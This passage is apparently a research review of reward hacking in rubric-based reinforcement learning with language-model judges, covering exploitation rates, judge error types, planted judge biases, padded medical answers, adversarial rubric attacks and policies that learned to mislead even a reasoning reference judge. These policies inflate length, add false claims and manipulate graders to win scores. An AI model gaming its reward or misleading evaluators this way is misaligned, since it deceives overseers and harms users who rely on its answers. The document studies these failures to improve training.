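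With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 at the start to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then slipped to 0.353 at the same steps. These declines are much milder than the collapse on ResearchQA. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together throughout.

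The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria.

| Training judge | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 350 | Step 400 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2143 | 0.2545 | 0.2925 | 0.2820 | 0.2847 | 0.2797 | 0.2773 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2143 | 0.2660 | 0.3029 | 0.3173 | 0.3190 | 0.3134 | 0.3159 |

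The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost 19 percent of its gain by step 450. The paper reports a 25 percent loss, which doesn't match its own scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B peaked at step 350 with a score 0.027 higher, and it kept 97 percent of its gain. Its score had leveled off by step 350, although one caption describes the policy as still improving at the final checkpoint.

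Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the decline over the same 450 steps from 0.0152 to 0.0031, or by about four-fifths, and left about 60 percent more improvement at the end. This is the best available estimate of how much of the decline comes from the judge, but each figure comes from one training run, so the exact proportions could easily change in a repeat. Judges that compared whole answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the stronger judge.

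The panel is an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts even when one is more common. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, within the panel members' range of 79.4 to 81.3, so by this measure it was as good a judge as the models that checked it. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

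The experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models rather than from the trained policies, so their verdicts can't show whether the panel stays accurate once a policy has adapted to a judge over hundreds of training steps. Using three companies' models gives some protection, but perhaps less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

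### The share of new credit that is false

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured what the policy gained credit for as training went on. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

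In the chicken example, suppose the judge credited only the safe thawing method at step 100. At step 125 it also credits the warning against thawing on the counter (weight 3), changing the water (2), cooking straight after thawing (2) and the time estimate (1), which adds a weight of 8. All three panel judges reject the warning, and two of the three reject the time estimate. A credit counts as false only when the panel is unanimous, so only the warning counts, and the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. This strict rule makes the measured rates conservative.

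| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in science, most of the new credit was already false at the first checkpoint. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, roughly a fifth was false throughout, so the policy could still learn from the judge's errors.

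Larger policies had the same problem. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the rate of false credit began near 39 percent for both and rose by about 25 points. Both policies earned higher panel scores than the 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest policy's panel score was highest at the last checkpoint, step 400. False credit can therefore become much more common well before the panel score starts to fall.

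The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge's errors don't become more frequent. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10 new criteria by chance between any two checkpoints. If the policy learns to meet 15 others early in training but only 5 later, the rate rises from 40 to 67 percent. The increase measured in medicine was almost exactly the same.

The two reward curves are stronger evidence than the rate that the policy increasingly earned its reward from the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. If GPT-4o-mini's error rates had stayed fixed, its score would have leveled off too.

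### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs with the 7-billion-parameter policy produced 53,447 false credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge was wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Example from the chicken rubric |
|---|---|---|
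| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | The response says to change the water but not how often |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The judge counts "keep an eye on it" as a warning against the counter |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The judge counts the cooking time as an estimate of the thawing time |

In most errors of the first kind, the judge checked only one of a criterion's two conditions. These errors made up 32.9 percent of all false credits. The judge made them despite instructions to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Splitting compound criteria might help more than repeating the instruction, but the experiment didn't test this.

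GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and they barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these errors reflect a general limitation of grading by rubric rather than weaknesses specific to one model. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 was also a member of the panel, so its interpretation of the criteria influenced both which verdicts counted as false and how the paper explains them.

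In all three kinds of error, the judge gives credit for coming close to a requirement. A longer response comes close to more requirements, so writing more is an easy way to earn false credit. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they grew to 2.4 and 1.6 times, respectively. A longer response may also earn legitimate credit by meeting more criteria, but the extra growth with the weaker judge is consistent with the pattern of errors.

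### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the policy begins to exploit a particular one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes CHERRL, a test environment that avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times b$$

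One judge supplies the rubric score. A second judge looks for one planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds that feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the policy on the total but track the two parts separately. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

They planted four preferences, one at a time: particular words, a warm tone with blessings, self-praise in the response, and a fixed format. They tested each preference on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions, for a total of eight runs. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses had each passed a threshold. To reduce the influence of any single threshold, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

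| Planted preference | Dataset | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Warm tone | VerInstruct | not exploited | – |
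| Fixed format | HealthBench | not exploited | – |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to appear in successful responses before exploitation began. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about equally common in both, and a ratio near 0.5 means it was much less common in successful responses.

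Features with higher ratios were generally exploited sooner. The researchers suggest that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training on the rubric makes it more frequent anyway, and the policy soon receives the bonus as well. Self-praise mostly appeared in poor answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. This explanation is sensible but rests on only six runs. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare, because GRPO can't reinforce a feature such as a blessing if no response in the group contains it.

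Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed format. That format was difficult for Qwen3-4B, which produced it in only 66 percent of attempts when the researchers asked for it directly, compared with 95 percent or more for the other features. Using bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 changed how soon exploitation began, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to emerge.

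Some biases hurt the policy much more than others. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that learned to use particular words scored 44.4 and the one that learned a warm tone scored 43.2, both slightly above the untrained model. The self-praising policy scored 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies that exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model.

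Arena-Hard, which compares whole answers, often failed to detect the damage. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, two points above the policy trained without a planted bias. The researchers suspect that the comparison model was biased toward some of the same habits.

These runs show that even when the rubric stays the same, a bias in the judge is enough to make the proxy reward rise while the rubric score stalls or falls. They don't show how often this happens with ordinary judges. A clean score above 0.5 counted as success, so a bonus of 0.5 was probably much larger than most natural biases. The clean score also came from a language model, which may have its own biases.

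A short test of a rubric reward can miss exploitation. If these runs had ended at step 200, three of the six cases would have gone unnoticed.

Arithmetic experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review support the same conclusion. When a checker wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When it wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A trigger that earned the wrong reward only half the time had no such effect, because the policy never learned to exploit it.

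Chance also affects whether a policy learns to exploit an error in the judge. In another study covered by the review, a policy trained against a yes-or-no judge of mathematics answers collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly into giving empty answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once, and Yang and colleagues did the same for all but one. A repeat run could peak much earlier or later. All three rubric studies also trained Qwen models, as did 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in the review, and other model families may learn different shortcuts.

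### What is missing without a preference model

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policies peaked near step 240 on HealthBench-Hard and at step 200 on HealthBench. The similar timing may be a coincidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate about four times that of Yang and colleagues, and the two teams started from different policies. Both teams plotted scores against training steps rather than KL divergence, so neither study shows how much optimization took place before the peak.

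The comparison between judges is sounder because the two runs had the same settings. It shows that a stronger judge can delay the peak, raise it and reduce the fall afterwards. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar benefit from larger preference reward models. In both cases a more accurate reward resisted overoptimization for longer, but we can't tell from these results whether a rubric resists it for longer than a preference model of similar accuracy.

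It would be easy to add the missing test to the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B would label the pairs used to train a preference model, which would then replace the rubric reward in an otherwise identical run.

If the policy trained against the preference model peaked below 0.29 on HealthBench and then fell quickly, even a rubric with a weak judge would have done better. If it peaked at 0.30 and stayed there until step 450, the preference model would have done better than the rubric with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but worse than the same rubric with GPT-OSS-120B as judge.

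The second outcome is quite possible because the choice of judge made a large difference. At step 450, the two medical policies were 0.039 apart on HealthBench. Zhang and colleagues' best refined rubric beat the on-policy preference model by 0.048 on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different policies and grading set-ups. Still, a test of rubrics against preference models could produce opposite results depending on which judge applies the rubric.

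## When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A response can earn full marks from a careful judge and still be bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover, like the chicken answer that recommends hot water. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in the medical run trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two judges.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

The researchers compared the final policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 medical prompts. A panel of three frontier models judged the answers once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the final policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent without it. (The appendix's counts, which exclude ties, give 86.3 and 82.2 percent.) Both methods produced a winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the majority chose the final policy with the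 rubric and the starting model without it.

The same models judged both times, so the reversal comes from what the researchers asked them to assess. Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer on scales from 1 to 7. The last column repeats the test on HealthBench prompts.

| Scale | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
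| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result on HealthBench to its rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding errors. That weighting can't explain the ratings in the table, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them. Length is a more likely reason, since answers grew to 2.8 times their original length on the first set of prompts but only 1.7 times on HealthBench.

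The researchers then compared all four training runs, using GPT-5.4 alone. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The science policy trained with the stronger judge came closest to its starting model, but won only 37.6 percent of comparisons against it. The stronger judge removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The rubric may not explain all of the remaining decline, since about a fifth of the new credit from GPT-OSS-120B was false.

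### Biases of judges without a rubric

These judges had no list of criteria for each prompt, but their instructions favored short answers. They had to count false claims and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Conciseness and relevance both penalize extra text directly. The correctness scale gives a 5 for one or two minor errors, a 3 for three or four, and a 1 for five or more. An answer that grows from ten claims with one error to thirty claims with three errors drops from 5 to 3, even though the share of false claims is the same.

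*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used different judges and instructions, although its instructions also mentioned unnecessary length. Both judges preferred the trained policy on dialogue tasks, and they almost always preferred it on writing tasks, so asking judges to consider length doesn't make them reject every trained policy.

The two judges disagreed only in science, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy despite detecting its padding. When DeepSeek checked the pairs the trained policy had won for unhelpful or repeated material, that policy's answers passed at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 42 percent for the untrained model's. DeepSeek apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

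When judges compare answers without a rubric, their verdicts depend partly on how much they value completeness, and capable judges can disagree about that. The evidence of harm is strongest in medicine, where all five judge models across the two studies preferred the untrained model, but physicians did not compare the answers in either study.

### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics say too much about what to include and too little about what to avoid. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and criteria about correctness or absence carried 8.6 percent. (The remaining 1.1 percent fitted neither group.)

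| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
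| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All correctness or absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

A criterion that mentions correctness can still be a presence criterion. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) classifies "correctly states that X" as presence, because a response meets it by including one particular fact. The judge has to check that fact but not the response's other claims.

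The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which it can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. The small decline in the last row comes entirely from criteria about leaving things out. Scores on criteria about errors improved slightly, which doesn't fit well with the lower ratings for factual correctness. However, those criteria carry so little weight that they had little effect on training.

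The chicken rubric shows how false claims can raise a score. A short answer recommends thawing the chicken in a sealed bag in cold water and changing the water every 30 minutes. It meets two of the five criteria and earns 5/11. A longer version adds three pieces of advice:

- Don't thaw the chicken on the counter, because the meat will dry out.
- Cook it straight after thawing, for about 20 minutes.
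- Expect thawing to take half an hour.

The danger on the counter is bacteria, not dryness, and a whole chicken needs far more than 20 minutes in the oven and far more than half an hour to thaw. Yet a perfect judge would have to mark all five criteria as met by the longer answer, because they require a warning, an instruction to cook at once and an estimate of the time, and the answer contains all three.

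| Rubric | Short, correct answer | Longer answer with three false claims |
|---|---|---|
| The original five criteria | 5/11 (0.45) | 11/11 (1.00) |
| With "contains no false statements" added, weight 1 | 6/12 (0.50) | 11/12 (0.92) |
| With the same criterion added, weight 6 | 11/17 (0.65) | 11/17 (0.65) |

With a weight of 1, the new criterion makes up 8 percent of the total weight, close to the share that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The answer loses that point for its first false claim and nothing more for the other two. For the two answers to tie, the criterion would have to make up 35 percent of the total weight.

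A rubric can also be incomplete because its author misunderstood the request. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to get better at Spanish, but who also gives a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article on economics. If the rubric's author takes the request literally, the rubric rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. Agreement between judges does not reveal this problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, judges can apply a rubric consistently even if it has nothing to do with the outcome it is supposed to serve.

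The evidence that presence criteria caused the decline is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints and found that answers meeting more presence criteria were longer, with a correlation of 0.53. For correctness and absence criteria, the correlation with length was about zero. Meeting more presence criteria also correlated with the number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Longer answers may therefore have received lower correctness ratings because they contained more claims, not because each claim was less reliable, though a patient who acts on a false claim can still be harmed.

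Comparing each prompt with itself controls for differences in difficulty between prompts, but not for the effect of training time. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate in this analysis, even if neither affects the other. A stronger test would be to change the share of presence criteria and retrain the model, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Missing criteria or the weighted sum

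*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same kind of reversal in medicine but attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets easy points offset a serious failure. In one test case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that wordy text not distract the user from advice to seek emergency care.

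The researchers tested this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, more than enough to offset the 0.9 points lost by deleting the most important advice. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points. Both harmful edits changed the reward less than a paraphrase with the same meaning, which raised it by 1.1 points.

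They then trained policies with several versions of the reward. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria.

| Medical training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
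| Same criteria in groups, credit only if a whole group is met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum with one criterion added about answering the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and asking for one overall score recovered 10.7. Neither change reworded the criteria, so the weighted sum appears to cause part of the decline. But the paper's statement that the medical criteria "are not to blame" is too strong, because most of the loss remained in both cases.

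The last row of the table also supports the explanation based on missing criteria. The added criterion requires the response to answer what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping. Combining it with the single overall score raised appropriateness to 44.1, recovering almost two-thirds of the loss. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the new criterion resembles the physicians' criteria. Still, the two explanations are compatible. In the editing experiment, the unnecessary test was not penalized because no criterion forbade it, and deleting the advice lowered the score only slightly because the advice was a small part of the sum.

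The paper rules out length as the cause because answers 42 percent shorter scored about the same. Those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, so length could be part of the problem. But it can't be the whole problem, because with one overall score, the answers averaged 10,700 characters and scored almost 10 points higher than the shortened ones.

The result was weaker outside medicine. In science, the versions that kept the criteria's wording recovered at most 3.2 of the about 11 points lost, measured with a different set of appropriateness criteria. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The rubrics also differed in length and style between subjects, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the subject.

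When the researchers repeated the medical run and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. If appropriateness is the reference reward, no saved checkpoint was better than the untrained model. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's errors took about 200 steps to start lowering the HealthBench score. The set-ups differ, but an incomplete rubric can evidently do harm long before a policy learns to exploit the judge.

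### Rubrics for tasks that cannot be done

The medical rubrics were mostly reasonable but incomplete. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) shows that a generated rubric can also require a false answer. Its benchmark contains 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for a single, definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of preventing infection and gives no such probability, so an honest response has to explain why it can't give one.

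A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for stating a probability of "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that stated this probability and 36 to an honest answer.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers had eleven language models write rubrics from the questions and evidence. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answer against the rubric. The attack succeeded if this answer scored at least as high as a prepared honest answer and violated the task's certificate, a written list of the claims the evidence does and does not allow.

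Attacks succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, attacks succeeded 36 to 98 percent of the time. Rubrics based on the certificates resisted all 45 attacks. This shows that better rubrics are possible, but the certificates also defined which answers counted as violations, so the test favored the rubrics based on them.

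A generic rubric requiring decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64 percent of the hard tasks. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least that often. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. The rubrics from the four most robust models failed less often than the generic one, so specific criteria don't always have this effect.

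The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, attacks and grades, the attack success rate was 33 percent when Claude Opus 5 did the checking, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The failures were also concentrated in certain kinds of task. Against rubrics written by three Claude models, attacks succeeded on 52 to 60 percent of tasks with insufficient evidence but on none of those with a false premise.

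The attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't. In a smaller test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, an honest answer always received the highest rubric score. Choosing the answer with the highest rubric score produced violations on 28 percent of the 18 tasks, compared with 44 percent for choosing at random.

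Best-of-5 sampling applies about 0.8 nats of optimization, far too little to show what hundreds of training steps would do. The attacks prove that dishonest answers can score highly, but only a training run could show whether a policy would learn to produce them.

### Whether a preference model would notice

A preference label covers the whole response. An annotator who notices the 20-minute cooking time can choose the short answer about the chicken, even though nobody wrote a criterion about cooking times. Similarly, if the medical panel had labeled preferences without a rubric, its labels would mostly have favored the starting model's answers over the final policy's. This is the best reason to expect a preference model to catch what a rubric omits.

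However, developers usually collect the pairs before the policy changes, and a preference model can learn from them to reward length. In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800 over training. Among the shorter answers, the longer one in a pair may often be better because it covers more, but a model that learned this could keep rewarding length in answers the same annotators would find bloated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives length bias as a reason to use rubrics instead of preference models.

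The nearest evidence is mixed. Replacing the weighted sum with one overall score raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.7, so a single score can make easy points less likely to replace important ones. But the judge in that test still read the full rubric, and the policy still wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. In the medical runs by Zhang and colleagues, the on-policy preference model beat the plain rubric when GPT-4.1 compared whole answers. The preference model may have learned something the rubric left out, or it may have learned only GPT-4.1's preferences.

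The medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues would help answer the question if it also trained a policy on a preference model and the panel rated that policy's answers on the same scales. If factual correctness and relevance held steady while the rubric-trained policy's fell, the preference model's overall score would have reflected faults that the rubric missed. If conciseness again fell by nearly three points, the preference model would have failed to penalize the same padding.

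## Whether a judge that reasons solves the problem

In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing a weak judge with a stronger one removed most of the late decline. Another way to strengthen a judge is to have it write out its reasoning before scoring. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges for up to 1,200 steps.

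### Judges trained to copy a reference

The design follows the 2022 scaling-law experiments. GPT-OSS-120B, the reference, scored responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. Judges built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on about 164,000 of these scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly, much as a preference reward model does. But they learned from scores rather than pairs, so their training did not use the Bradley-Terry formula.

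The reasoning judges first learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then practised with GRPO. A judge that predicted $\hat{s}$ when the reference had given $s$ earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so a miss of three points cost 0.11. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output. Before it, between 5 and 10 percent of their verdicts were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1 percent were.

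Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO on new instructions. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which makes exact ties rare. GPT-OSS-120B graded the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. Running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

### Similar agreement, different curves

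Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges. Their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then fell, even with a 14B training judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, much as larger reward models did in 2022. With the 14B judge, a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline at any of the four strengths tested.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference reward rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then steeply, and did not fall. It still declined with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the peak was higher and the decline milder than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

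A test on stored responses would not have predicted these differences. The next table shows each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on 738 responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference reward during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
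| 8B, imitated the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, learned to reason from scores alone | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, learned to reason from scores alone | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitated medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with full reasoning |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell more severely than with medium-length reasoning |

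Three of these judges agree with the reference almost equally well, at 85.9 or 86.0, but their policies had three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement is among those whose policies collapsed. The 738 responses came from the same mixture as the judges' training data, but a policy trained for hundreds of steps can write text unlike anything in that mixture.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the result either. The judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without seeing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, did no better in training than judges that didn't reason. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, with no fine-tuning, produced only small improvements. The judges whose policies kept improving had copied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning at full length, an average of 982 tokens per verdict, compared with 200 for the medium version and 43 for the short one.

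### Good criteria in the hands of a weak judge

If a judge needs information about the reference's reasoning, a rubric might supply it with less compute. Liu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each instruction and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge during both the judge's training and the policy's. The rubrics raised an untuned Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but raised the fine-tuned judge's only from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies trained with the fine-tuned judge overoptimized much as they had without rubrics.

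This separates having the right criteria from being able to apply them. GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the rubrics and graded the policies, so the criteria came from the same source as the standard of success. The judge still rewarded responses that GPT-OSS-120B marked down. But the comparison with the reasoning judges is imperfect, because GPT-OSS-120B wrote each rubric from the instruction alone, whereas the reasoning that the other judges imitated discussed the particular response. The rubrics may therefore have left out faults that the reasoning covered.

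The experiment also doesn't test a rubric reward in the usual sense. The rubric was only extra text in the judge's prompt, and the judge still returned one score from 0 to 9 without having to check each criterion. After training on so many scores, it may have predicted them well while making little use of the rubric, which would fit the gain of only 1.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also used a single call for a whole rubric, but the judge had to return a separate yes or no for every criterion. In the chicken example, such a judge has to mark whether response B warns against the counter. A scoring judge given the same rubric can give B an 8 for being thorough without checking for that warning.

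*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes an informal argument that separate verdicts carry a stronger signal. Suppose a judge compares two responses, and one criterion has a share $\alpha$ of the influence on its overall verdict. The information that the verdict gives about that criterion, relative to a verdict on the criterion alone, is

$$\frac{I_{\text{overall}}}{I_{\text{separate}}} = \alpha^2\,\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{p_s(1-p_s)}$$

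where $p_o$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities that the judge prefers the first response overall and on that criterion. With ten equally influential criteria and evenly matched responses, the ratio is 0.01. An overall verdict does carry information about all ten criteria at once, so this figure overstates the loss if the aim is to improve the response as a whole.

Separate verdicts would not necessarily have kept the policies from declining. The policies trained by Yang and colleagues declined under separate verdicts, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, replacing separate verdicts with one overall score recovered more than a third of the loss in medicine. The result from Liu and colleagues is therefore mainly evidence that giving a fine-tuned scoring model a good rubric doesn't make it resist overoptimization for longer. Their study is still a rare case in which researchers ran the same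 kind of judge with and without written criteria until the reference reward fell under both.

### The reference judge was misled too

The curves rise under the reasoning judges, but when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that the policy had learned a consistent way of misleading judges. In the example they print, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words and the policy didn't write one. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that the response was appropriate and gave it a 9.

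The judge's instructions already warned about responses written to manipulate the score, because earlier experiments had produced some. The researchers reworded the instructions several times to catch this particular behavior, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The outputs also misled another judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy won about 90 percent of these comparisons, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2) or o4-mini (79.8). It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the opponent was the stronger o3-mini. A second Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, and its outputs were also misleading. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored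 lower on Arena-Hard, so the starting model matters too.

By the usual definition, these runs never showed overoptimization, because the reference reward didn't fall. Yet the untrained model would have served a user better. The formula for a judge's score under fixed error rates also shows how the reference reward can rise while responses get worse, if the error rates change. Suppose a policy's responses truly meet 60 percent of their criteria early in training and 10 percent later, while the share of unmet criteria that the reference wrongly credits rises from 10 to 90 percent. If the reference never rejects a met criterion, its score rises from 64 to 91 percent.

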